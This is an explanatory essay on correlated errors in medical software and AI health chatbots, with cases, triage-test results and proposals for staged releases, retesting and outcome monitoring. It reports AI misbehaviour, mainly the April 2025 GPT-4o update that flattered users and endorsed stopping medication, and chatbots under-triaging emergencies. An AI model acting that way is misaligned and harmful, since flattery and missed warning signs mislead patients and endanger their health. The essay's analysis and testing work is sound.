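### Breast screening invitations

On 2 May 2018 the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced that since 2009 a computer failure had kept an estimated 450,000 women in England from receiving their final invitation to breast screening. He said the failure might have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them. Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) objected that news reports were treating this estimate as a known number of deaths.

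Most of the announcement was mistaken. Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) explains that the programme had always used a woman's year of birth to decide when to stop inviting her. Her last invitation came in the calendar year in which she turned 68, 69 or 70, so some women were still 67 when they received it. In November 2013, officials published a specification under which clinics would keep screening women every 36 months until they reached 71. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) concluded that nobody had meant to change the policy. Nobody changed the software or told the clinics, and the mismatch went unnoticed for about four years.

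A database introduced in 2016 let Public Health England see women's ages at screening nationwide for the first time. While checking these data, the agency's staff noticed that some women were not getting the final invitation set out in the specification. They suspected an algorithm that assigned women to AgeX, a trial of screening at younger and older ages. The trial team told them the algorithm was working as designed, but the agency's staff did not take full account of this advice.

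The number of women affected fell with each recount. The figure of 450,000 included women who had moved away or died. In June, Hunt gave a new figure of 195,565, and officials later reduced it to about 122,000. Most of these women had still received every invitation the system was designed to send. The reviewers found that only about 5,000 women had missed an invitation they should have had under the older rules, over nine years and for reasons such as clinics running late and staff errors in two complicated computer systems.

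The estimate of lives shortened fell too. National Health Executive put it at 75 in June, and Postelnicu's *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds* gives the December figure as "zero to 34". Even that range is uncertain, because nobody yet knows how much one more screening at about 70 helps. Oxford's Cancer Epidemiology Unit, which runs AgeX, expects to publish the first results on deaths in 2027 or 2028. The unit also says that using the year of birth made women's invitations start and end about six months earlier on average, without reducing the number they received.

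Public Health England contacted the women on its list and offered them another screening, and clinics worked evenings and weekends to provide it. If the reviewers are right, the warning was also a shared error, since one misunderstanding led officials to alarm more than 100,000 women who had not missed a screening. According to the UK government's *Government response to the Independent Breast Screening Review recommendations* (2019), Public Health England built the exact age limits into the software's safety checks, and officials began to review 35 indicators every month. Doctors were also to examine the cases of individual women with cancer to see whether a missed screening had harmed them.

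### A US algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Software of this type scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms at a large academic hospital.

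The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and hospitals used this as a measure of need. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally ill White patients, although it did not use race as an input. At the score that qualified patients for the programme automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above this score with sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of the qualifying group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

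Checking how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would have missed the problem, because its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs and predictions, along with records of the patients' health. The earliest scores they studied were from 2013, six years before they published their results.

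Doctors made the final decision about many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health had been chosen.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on an experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This version reduced the bias by 84% on the manufacturer's measure, but it had not yet reached hospitals when the study appeared. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure how many patients became sicker because they missed out on the programme.

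Using several companies' products might not have helped. Predicting cost was standard across the industry, so a hospital that bought a different algorithm could easily have got the same bias.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The best-known test of an AI health tool took place from 9 to 11 January 2026, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported that the tool under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies.

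Clinicians wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one with test results and examination findings. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care, which produced 960 questions. For each question, ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department immediately. Three doctors had already agreed on the correct answers.

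The 51.6% is 33 of 64 answers about two scenarios. In 28 of 32 answers, the tool under-triaged an asthma attack that was getting worse despite an inhaler. It under-triaged diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The researchers also tested four emergencies that were more obvious: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these.

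Across the six scenarios combined, the tool under-triaged 17% of emergencies. Neither percentage measures how often it would fail in real life, which depends on which emergencies people ask about. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher in medical computing, told TechTarget that such chatbots are "least safe at the clinical extremes". The results support this for mild conditions, where the tool recommended unnecessary care in 64.8% of answers. His description fits emergencies less closely, since the tool handled obvious cases well and a less obvious one very badly.

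The asthma result shows what a shared error could look like. The tool made the same mistake in nearly every answer, whatever the patient's race or sex. The error rates for the six emergencies imply a correlation of about 0.7 between two answers about the same emergency. Part of this correlation is probably because a worsening asthma attack is harder to judge than a stroke, and doctors might find it harder too.

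The test also differed from an ordinary conversation. The tool had instructions to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask questions first. Some answers that counted as wrong also told the patient when to seek emergency care sooner. The fuller version included the patient's blood carbon dioxide level as a warning sign, which few people with asthma know. But including it cannot explain the whole result, because the tool under-triaged the asthma attack in 15 of 16 answers when it had only the symptoms.

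ChatGPT was also inconsistent in displaying its message directing users to crisis support. For one patient who was considering suicide and had a method in mind, the message appeared in all 16 conversations that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that also included test results, even though those results did not make the patient any safer.

OpenAI has changed the model since then. Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists a version of GPT-5 mini, while free users now get GPT-5.5 Instant. In June, OpenAI reported that the new model was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. Doctors who reviewed its answers found that it missed warning signs or failed to refer patients less often than both older models and doctors who wrote their own answers. This is encouraging, but the company chose the questions and did not report results for the asthma and diabetes scenarios. Nobody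 appears to have published a repeat of the January test on the newer model.

### The same test on OpenEvidence

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) put the same 960 questions to OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

| Result | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
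| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| – with symptoms only | 46.9% | 25% |
| – with test results and examination findings | 56.2% | 0% |
| Home-care cases sent for unnecessary care | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| – with symptoms only | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| – with test results and examination findings | 34.4% | 57.8% |

OpenEvidence was much safer in the emergencies, but the comparison again depends on only two scenarios. The researchers also tested the tools at different times, so a newer version of ChatGPT might have done better. OpenEvidence declined to give a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 answers, all about less urgent cases with symptoms only. A refusal may be sensible if the tool lacks information, but it leaves the user to decide what to do.

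In borderline cases, 13.3% of ChatGPT Health's answers shifted when someone played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when no one did. Playing down the symptoms had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence.

For mild conditions, however, both tools recommended unnecessary care about two-thirds of the time. A patient who checked one tool's advice against the other's would often have received the same overcautious advice from both.

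### Drug doses and search summaries

OpenEvidence has also made mistakes about medicines. The UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (September 2026) described a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In the study, the tool gave a dangerously high dose for a heart medicine and relied on inapplicable research when answering a question about managing a miscarriage. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools alongside other sources.

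Two examples cannot show how often OpenEvidence makes such mistakes. It is also unclear whether other clinicians asking about the same heart medicine would have received the same dose. That depends on whether the mistake came from a source the tool uses every time or from randomness in how it chooses words. Asking the same question many times, with different phrasing and from different accounts, would help show which.

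The evidence that Google's AI Overviews gave the public wrong advice is stronger. The Guardian's journalists found the misleading liver test ranges and the advice on pancreatic cancer in live search results, where anyone who typed a similar question could have seen them. Google has not published how many people did, and the journalists did not establish whether anyone missed treatment or changed their diet as a result.

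### One update for every ChatGPT user

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that accidentally made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, far too agreeable. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT was flattering them and praising bad ideas. One reported that it had congratulated them on stopping their medication. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

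OpenAI later explained that it had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had weakened another part of the training that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway.

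Within days, a single change in training had altered the answers of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The model mostly agreed with whatever each person already believed, so users didn't all get the same wrong medical advice. Someone who wanted to stop a medicine and someone who wanted to take too much of it could both have received encouragement. The errors had the same cause, but they would have looked unrelated to anyone who compared only the advice.

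OpenAI withdrew the update within days, while the fault in the heart-risk calculator lasted about seven years. The flattery was obvious to ordinary users, who posted examples online. A slightly wrong risk score looks the same as a correct one, so the patient has no reason to complain.

### How much injury did the errors cause?

| Case | Strongest evidence of error | People who received wrong results or advice | Injury |
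|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-risk calculator | Reached many people | Up to 270,000 | Not measured, but the regulator judged the risk low |
| Breast screening | Reached many people | About 5,000, or about 122,000 under the 2013 wording | Estimated at 0 to 34 lives shortened |
| US care-management algorithm | Reached many people | Unknown, but hospitals used it for millions of patients | Not measured |
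| ChatGPT Health | Shown in a test | Unknown | Not measured |
| OpenEvidence | Shown in tests | Unknown | Not measured |
| AI Overviews | Reached the public | Unknown | Not measured |
| ChatGPT update of April 2025 | Reached most users | Unknown for health advice | Not measured |
| Sodium bromide | One patient | One | One man in hospital |

No one has measured how many injuries were caused by any of the errors that reached many people. The closest figure is an estimate for breast screening, and its range includes zero.

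Of the people in the table, only the man who replaced his salt with sodium bromide has a documented injury. His case shows that someone can be seriously harmed after consulting a chatbot, but not whether chatbot errors are correlated across users, because nobody knows whether other people who asked the same question received the same answer.

The fault may have harmed patients even though no injuries were measured. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to have crossed a treatment threshold because of the faulty risk scores. Suppose this meant five in each practice, or 13,000 people in all, and that half of them went without a statin they should have been offered. If each had a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, and the drug would have cut that risk by a quarter, the fault would have caused about 160 heart attacks and strokes. That is about one for every 16 practices,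 and the patient's doctor would have had no reason to blame the software.

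## Does uniform advice slow the discovery of errors?

To find out whether advice is wrong, researchers usually have to compare people who followed it with similar people who did something else. If a whole population follows the same advice, there may be nobody to compare them with. But a company that advises millions of people can see far more cases than any doctor.

Suppose doctors have two treatments for a disease. Treatment A helps 80% of patients and treatment B helps 50%, but nobody knows this yet. Doctors have tried each on five patients, and by bad luck only two recovered on A, while three recovered on B. An adviser that always recommends the treatment with the better record will recommend B. As more patients take B, its record will probably settle near 50%. A's record will stay at 40%, because nobody is taking it. The adviser will switch to A only if B's record falls below 40%.

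B's record has about a 65% chance of never falling below 40%. That chance would be the same even if A helped 95% of patients, because A's record can't change while nobody takes A. If B's record does fall below 40%, the adviser goes back to A and usually stays with it, although another early failure can make it switch to B again. Overall, an adviser that starts from these ten results has about a 70% chance of settling on the worse treatment.

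Each of the adviser's recommendations was reasonable given the results so far. The adviser failed because it did no *exploration*, which means trying options that do not currently look best in order to learn whether they are better than they look.

### One pool of users or several groups

Hedden and Raghavan use this kind of problem to compare a monoculture with a polyculture. In their model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each with a fixed chance of success. Everyone picks the option with the better record so far. In the monoculture, each person sees the results of everyone before them. In the polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results, apart from a few early results that all the groups share.

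Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to misidentify the better option. The better option is misidentified if, counting all the results at the end, the worse option's record is at least as good.

The proof relies on each group eventually settling on one option. If different groups settle on different options, results for both keep accumulating, and anyone who combines them can tell which option is better. The polyculture therefore fails only if every group settles on the worse option. If each group has probability p of settling on the worse option, and k groups start the same way but are independent afterwards, the probability that they all settle on it is pᵏ. With p at 0.7, as in the example, four groups would all settle on treatment B with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

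Separate groups don't help patients straight away, because each of the four groups still has a 70% chance of settling on B. The expected number of patients on the worse treatment is the same as with one group. Patients benefit only if someone collects the results from all the groups and tells the groups using B that A works better. For AI models, this would require rival companies to share their data or a health service to collect it.

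The theorem holds even if the polyculture has no more people in total than the monoculture. In simulations with 1,000 people, dividing them into more groups led to fewer failures. But the theorem assumes that everyone can see at once whether an option worked, that each option's chance of success never changes, and that people always choose the option with the better record. It also gives no estimate of how long the benefit takes to appear. Real treatments can take years to show their effects, so a health system might wait a long time for it.

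### Could one adviser still explore?

Hedden and Raghavan consider the lack of exploration perhaps the best objection to monoculture, but they give reasons to think it may do less damage in practice. Companies such as Google and Netflix already experiment by showing users some options that look slightly worse, to find out whether users prefer them. A single algorithm can do this systematically. One standard method adds a bonus to the score of any option with few results so far, which would soon lead the algorithm to try treatment A again. An ensemble could also help. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, an ensemble that pooled every firm's starting information identified the best candidates about as well as separate firms did.

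They doubt that users would accept an algorithm that explored on purpose, because nobody wants to buy a car that is probably worse so that later buyers can learn from it. Patients have an even stronger reason to object, because a company that secretly gave some of them advice it believed to be worse would be experimenting on them without their consent.

Users can supply some of the variation themselves. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that an algorithm can learn enough without deliberate experiments if people's preferences differ, if some ignore its recommendations, or if a few like taking risks. Many people ignore health advice, as some clinicians in the Kenyan trial did. But those who ignore advice often differ in income or health from those who follow it, and such differences helped hide the danger of putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

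Chatbots also give different answers by chance, and these differences are more useful to researchers because they don't depend on the patient. If a chatbot randomly told half of a group of similar patients to restart a blood thinner and the other half to wait, comparing the two halves' results could show which advice was better. Someone would have to record which answer each patient received, whether they followed it and what happened next.

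The theorem probably fits medicine better than hiring. A firm that loses its favourite candidate to a competitor has to try someone lower on the list, but doctors who prefer B don't have to try A unless B is in short supply.

### Disagreement among scientists

The philosopher Kevin Zollman had already found a similar effect in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). He simulated scientists choosing between two methods and varied how many colleagues' results each could see. Scientists who saw every result agreed sooner than those who saw fewer, but they were more likely to settle on the worse method, because an unlucky early result could turn all of them away from the better one at once.

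Zollman's main example is the cause of stomach ulcers. Some doctors suspected bacteria until 1954, when Eddy Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported finding none. Most researchers then dropped the idea. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacteria that Palmer had missed, and doctors now cure many ulcers with antibiotics.

In Zollman's simulations, strong initial opinions could also keep scientists disagreeing. When scientists had both strong opinions and few connections, they disagreed for so long that some kept using the worse method after the evidence against it should have convinced them. Disagreement was therefore most useful when it lasted long enough for scientists to test both methods and then ended.

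Disagreement also has little value if nobody studies its results. Surgeons and school doctors disagreed about tonsillectomy for decades before researchers ran good trials, and in the meantime thousands of children had operations they probably didn't need.

### Differences between doctors as natural experiments

In a natural experiment, similar people get different treatments for reasons unrelated to their health, without a researcher arranging it. Doctors' habits can create one in an emergency department, where patients usually see whichever doctor is free and some doctors prescribe a drug much more often than others.

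In *Opioid-Prescribing Patterns of Emergency Physicians and Risk of Long-Term Use* (2017), Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena compared older patients who had seen different emergency doctors at the same hospital. The most frequent prescribers of opioid painkillers gave them to 24% of these patients, and the least frequent gave them to 7%. Over the next year, patients of the frequent prescribers had about 30% higher odds of using opioids long term. Since the patients had not chosen their doctors, the prescriptions probably caused much of this difference.

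If all doctors followed the same AI model, researchers would have much less variation in treatment to compare. Suppose a drug raises patients' risk of death from 2% to 3%. If some doctors give it to 80% of their patients and others to 20%, the death rates in the two groups will be 2.8% and 2.2%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

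Now suppose a shared model narrows the rates of use to 55% and 45%. The death rates become 2.55% and 2.45%, and researchers need about 380,000 patients in each group. The gap in use is one-sixth as wide, so they need six squared, or 36, times as many patients. If the gap disappeared, this method would not work with any number of patients.

Uniform advice still allows other natural experiments. If a model recommends statins to everyone with a heart risk above 10%, researchers can compare patients just above that level with patients just below it, though this shows only whether the drug helps people whose risk is close to 10%. They can also compare patients from before and after an update, though anything else that changed at the same time could distort the result. Researchers would need to know the threshold for the first comparison and the date of the update for the second, and a company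 might not publish either.

### What randomized trials can replace

Randomized trials are a strong answer to the worry about uniform advice, because researchers assign treatments by chance and don't have to rely on differences in what doctors prescribe. Trials revealed the harm from beta-blockers and hormone therapy after differences between doctors had failed to. A population that got all its advice from one model could still discover the model's errors if researchers tested enough of that advice.

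Researchers need a reason to doubt advice before they test it. For example, a comparison of British and Israeli children led to the trial of early peanut eating. Ethics committees also generally want real uncertainty about which treatment is better before they allow a trial. If every adviser recommended the same treatment, doctors and patients might think the question was already settled, however weak the evidence was.

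Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect as many as one person in 1,000. Many trials end too soon to detect effects that take decades, and many leave out pregnant women or people with several illnesses. No one could test every combination of medicines separately, since 20 common medicines can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

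Uniform advice would do the most damage to learning on questions that trials are unlikely to answer, because medicine then relies heavily on comparing patients who happened to receive different care. Companies have little reason to pay for a trial of an old, cheap drug, and nobody could ethically assign babies to sleep on their fronts. Trials also seldom address many of the everyday questions people ask chatbots, such as how many days to wait with a cough before calling a doctor.

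### What one company can see

A company with millions of users can detect rare side effects that a single doctor would probably miss. Suppose a drug has an unknown side effect that affects one person in 10,000. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug will almost certainly never see a case. If a million people who take the drug use the same chatbot, about 100 of them will have the side effect. Even if only 20 mention it to the chatbot, the company could notice the pattern and add a warning to every later answer. Companies can also correct a model quickly. When an update made ChatGPT too agreeable in April 2025, OpenAI restored the earlier model within days.

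A shared error also gives people many chances to notice it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, describes a study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. If 1,000 clinicians saw the same false statement and each had that chance of detecting it, about 158 would notice, and a single report might be enough to correct it for everyone. Different mistakes made by 1,000 doctors would each have to be found separately.

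In practice, a convincing error might fool almost everybody. In the same study, 13% of the clinicians found none of the false statements, and clinicians as a group were no better at finding them when the stakes were higher.

Checking answers also reveals only errors that contradict something people already know. A liver specialist could see that Google's numbers were misleading, but a careful reader of a baby book in 1960 could not have known that it was dangerous for babies to sleep on their fronts. Finding an error like the one in the baby book requires information about what happened when people followed the advice.

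AI companies seldom have this information, because a conversation often ends with the advice. Suppose a chatbot tells 10,000 people with chest pain to rest at home, and 100 of them have heart attacks. The other 9,900 may be satisfied with the answer, while some of the 100 will be too ill to complain or will have died. User ratings would therefore make the advice look excellent.

Access to medical records could change this. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that OpenAI updated its health privacy notice on 19 November to allow training on conversations that draw on a user's connected records, unless the user has switched such training off. In July the company had promised not to train on these conversations. It still says that it does not train its main models on the records themselves.

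On 3 December OpenEvidence announced a free version that connects to patient records at any US practice. The company said that more than 60% of questions at the Cedars-Sinai health system already used information from the patient's record, but gave no data on accuracy or patient outcomes. Records like these could show, for example, that a patient went into hospital a week after the chatbot advised rest.

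Even perfect records would not fully solve the problem. If every patient took treatment B, the company would know how many recovered on B but would learn nothing new about A. To compare the two treatments, it would need data from patients elsewhere, from older records, or from users who had received or followed different advice.

### When AI text becomes evidence

An error can also last longer if it passes from one AI model to another. Many doctors now use AI to draft their notes, and Bahamonde (2026) argues in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts* that AI errors blur the line between what a doctor observed, inferred and verified. Suppose a drafting tool writes "no family history of heart disease" when the doctor never asked. A risk calculator that uses the note then gives the patient a lower risk score. Another model repeats the statement in a summary for a specialist,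 who has no way to tell that the doctor never asked.

Such errors build up if nobody removes them. If each visit has a 1% chance of adding one to a patient's record, 18% of records will contain at least one after 20 visits. Ashoo describes another 2026 study in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of the content of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models. Doctors who paste such text into records could add many unsupported statements, even if they catch the most obvious ones.

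AI-written articles can create a false impression of agreement. Someone who checks a chatbot's claim may find ten web pages that support it. If AI tools wrote nine of those pages from the tenth, all ten are only one source. A company that collects web text to train a new model could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one, and found that the models gradually lost information about rare cases. Keeping a tenth of the original human-written data greatly reduced the damage. Companies also filter their training data, so medical chatbots will not necessarily get worse in this way. But rare cases matter in medicine because an unusual reaction to a drug may be the first sign that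 the standard advice is wrong.

Tests may fail to detect shared errors. If researchers take the correct answers for a test from records that an earlier model helped write, a new model can score well by repeating the earlier model's mistakes.

### When doctors' errors and the model's errors combine

Doctors are well placed to notice a model's wrong advice because they can see the patient and often learn what happened later. This protection is weaker if the doctor and the model influence each other. Seugling summarises a late 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* as arguing that clinicians' reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up instead of cancelling out. Bihorac (2026) reports in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* that W. Michael Brode, in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* review, recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before consulting AI.

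A doctor can pass an error to the model by mentioning a suspected diagnosis. Bihorac describes a trial in which 70 US physicians worked through written cases with an AI tool. When the tool received a physician's three suggested diagnoses before answering, its answer included all three in 48% of cases. When it answered first, its list and the physician's overlapped completely in only 3%. This analysis covered 58 exchanges, a small sample, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the tool often repeated the physicians' suggestions.

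Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is wrong 20% of the time, and the model is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 2% of cases. If the model saw the doctor's diagnosis and endorsed half of the wrong ones, both would be wrong in 10% of cases. In those cases the doctor would feel more certain after consulting the model, and would have less reason to look for the error.

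Errors can also pass from the model to the doctor through *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested for it in Pakistan in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the cases.

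In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, muscle weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies typical of the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The altered advice suggested ALS, a different and usually fatal disease, and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. Physicians with access to the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes some who may never have seen the errors. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial could not measure whether it helped.

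A larger US study from 2023, led by Sarah Jabbour, found a similar effect with a model that made systematic errors, as shared models often do. Bihorac reports that 457 clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the model's biased predictions. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

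Doctors may become less watchful as models improve. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that clinicians who rarely see an AI error may miss the few that remain. Doctors and models can also make the same mistake without influencing each other. A study described in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* found that GPT-4 had many of the same biases as doctors. But it avoided the common human error of ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test.

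Some evidence supports Brode's recommendation that doctors should think first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that both doctors and members of the public deferred more to an AI model when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. But thinking first may not be enough. In an experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI tool became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. In the trial of 70 physicians, those who went first scored 82% and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

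According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that where AI is consistently better than doctors, it also does better alone than with a doctor correcting it. If hospitals therefore stopped doctors from overruling the model, patients might receive better care on average. But hospitals would lose the cases in which a doctor departed from the model's advice and the patient's recovery showed that the model had been wrong.

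## How can shared errors be limited while advice stays consistent?

AI companies can limit shared errors without letting advice vary as widely as it does among doctors. The simplest way is to release each update to users in stages.

### Releasing updates in stages

In a staged release, a company gives a new model to a small, randomly chosen group of users and keeps a similar group on the old one. If the new model gives worse advice, the company can withdraw it before most people have used it.

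Suppose 300,000 people a week ask a chatbot about a worsening asthma attack. The old model gives 10% of them wrong advice, and an update raises this to 15%. Releasing the update to everyone would give wrong advice to 15,000 more people each week, compared with 150 more if it were released to 1% of users. Comparing the 3,000 answers in that smaller group with 3,000 from the old model would almost certainly reveal the increase, as long as someone could tell which answers were wrong.

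A staged release mainly catches new errors on common subjects. If the old and new models have both learned the same wrong drug dose, the two groups will look alike. If only 300 people a week ask a question, about three of them will be in the test group, which is too few to show a difference.

Most of the evidence for staged release comes from other kinds of software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers worldwide at once, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. The company then adopted staged releases for such updates. But a trial can miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI first tried its overly agreeable April 2025 update on a small group, and it passed because those users liked it.

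The main drawback of staged release is delay. If the update in the example had instead halved the error rate, a week's trial on 1% of users would have left about 14,850 people with wrong advice that the new model would have avoided. A company should therefore send urgent corrections to everyone immediately and use staged release for general updates, whose effects are harder to predict.

Regulators could use a similar approach. In September 2026 the UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended the equivalent of a learner driver's "L-plates" for new models, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). A new model would work under close supervision until it had proved safe in practice.

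### Repeating the same test

A company can also ask every new version of its model the same medical questions and compare the answers with the previous version's. This catches errors on subjects the test covers, including old errors that an update brought back. Outsiders can do this too if the questions are public. For example, researchers could put the 960 triage questions from January 2026 to each new version of ChatGPT and see whether it still mishandles the asthma case.

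Testers need to ask each question many times, because a chatbot's answers vary. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in 20, asking once has a 95% chance of missing it, and asking 50 times cuts that chance to 8%. Asking 960 questions 50 times each produces 48,000 answers, which would take doctors 800 hours to grade at one minute per answer. An AI model could grade them much more cheaply, but models tend to give their own answers higher grades.

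The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised many of these issues in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering periodic retests and asking whether independent organisations could maintain the test questions. An AI grader would have to meet the same standards of independence as a human expert, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software through FDA review. Innolitics has proposed rerunning tests every night so that companies using another firm's model in their products would notice if it changed without warning.

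Public test questions can end up in a new model's training data. The model may then do well on the test without being any better at similar questions. Keeping some questions secret reduces this problem. A fixed test can also miss how a model behaves in ordinary use. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the FDA acknowledged this limitation in 2025.

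Retesting a model against official answers cannot reveal mistakes in those answers. For example, a test based on the baby books of 1960 would have penalised a model for telling parents to put babies to sleep on their backs, as is now recommended.

### Monitoring what happens to patients

To find an error that experts share, someone has to look at patients' health. A company or health service could record what advice each person received, link it to hospital and death records, and compare the outcomes of people who received different advice.

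Suppose one version of a model recommends starting a beta-blocker before surgery and another does not. If all patients followed the advice and died at the rates in the POISE trial, 3.1% with the drug and 2.3% without it, researchers would need about 6,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only a fifth of patients followed the recommendation to start the drug, the rates would be 2.46% and 2.3%, and researchers would need about 140,000 patients in each group. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might advise that many surgical patients, but a single hospital would not.

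The company would also have to assign people to versions at random. Otherwise the comparison could mislead, as early studies of hormone therapy did. A staged release creates suitable random groups, but the company would have to keep them separate long enough for any harm to appear.

Monitoring can produce many false alarms. If a company checked 1,000 health topics using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it would expect about 50 alarms even if nothing were wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but would require more patients to detect real errors. The company or health service would also need access to sensitive records, which many users may not want to share.

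The monitoring methods in the FDA's paper are less ambitious. Arnold & Porter lists repeat testing, clinician review of sample answers, and checks for declining performance. These could catch answers that contradict current medical knowledge, but in 2000 many clinicians would have approved advice to start a beta-blocker.

The UK commission recommended monitoring AI medical devices throughout their use. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in the National Health Service (NHS), said in response that a system's performance can change once it is in routine use. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the staff and systems to do it.

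### Telling people who received wrong advice

Correcting a model does not help someone who has already stopped a medicine because of its earlier answer. Makers of drugs and medical devices deal with a similar problem through recalls and safety notices. An AI company could search its stored conversations and write to people who had received a wrong answer.

Such notices limit the harm from errors that someone has already found. They are most useful when harm develops slowly, as it does for a patient who should be taking a statin. They would usually come too late for an asthma attack. People sometimes act on corrections. US hormone prescriptions, for example, fell by about a third within a year of the 2002 trial results. But those results were front-page news, and a message from a chatbot company might get less attention.

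The people who received a particular error are hard to find because the same mistake can be worded in many ways. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million conversations contain the error, and a search program finds 95% of them but also flags 1% of the others. The company would contact 9,500 people who had received the error and about 99,900 who had not. Contacting people unnecessarily can distress them, as when England's breast screening programme alarmed more than 100,000 women who had not missed a screening. A second check of the flagged conversations would help, as would a message that quoted the wrong advice and explained who needed to act.

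A company can't contact someone who searched without signing in. It also has to keep old health conversations to search them, which increases the damage if anyone steals the data. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI explained the fault in public posts, but a user who had stopped a medicine might never have seen them.

### Advice when the evidence is weak

Uniform advice works best when the evidence clearly favours one option for nearly everyone. Many guideline committees already label these cases "strong" recommendations, using a grading system called GRADE. They label a recommendation "conditional" if the best choice depends on the patient's circumstances or preferences, or if the evidence is uncertain.

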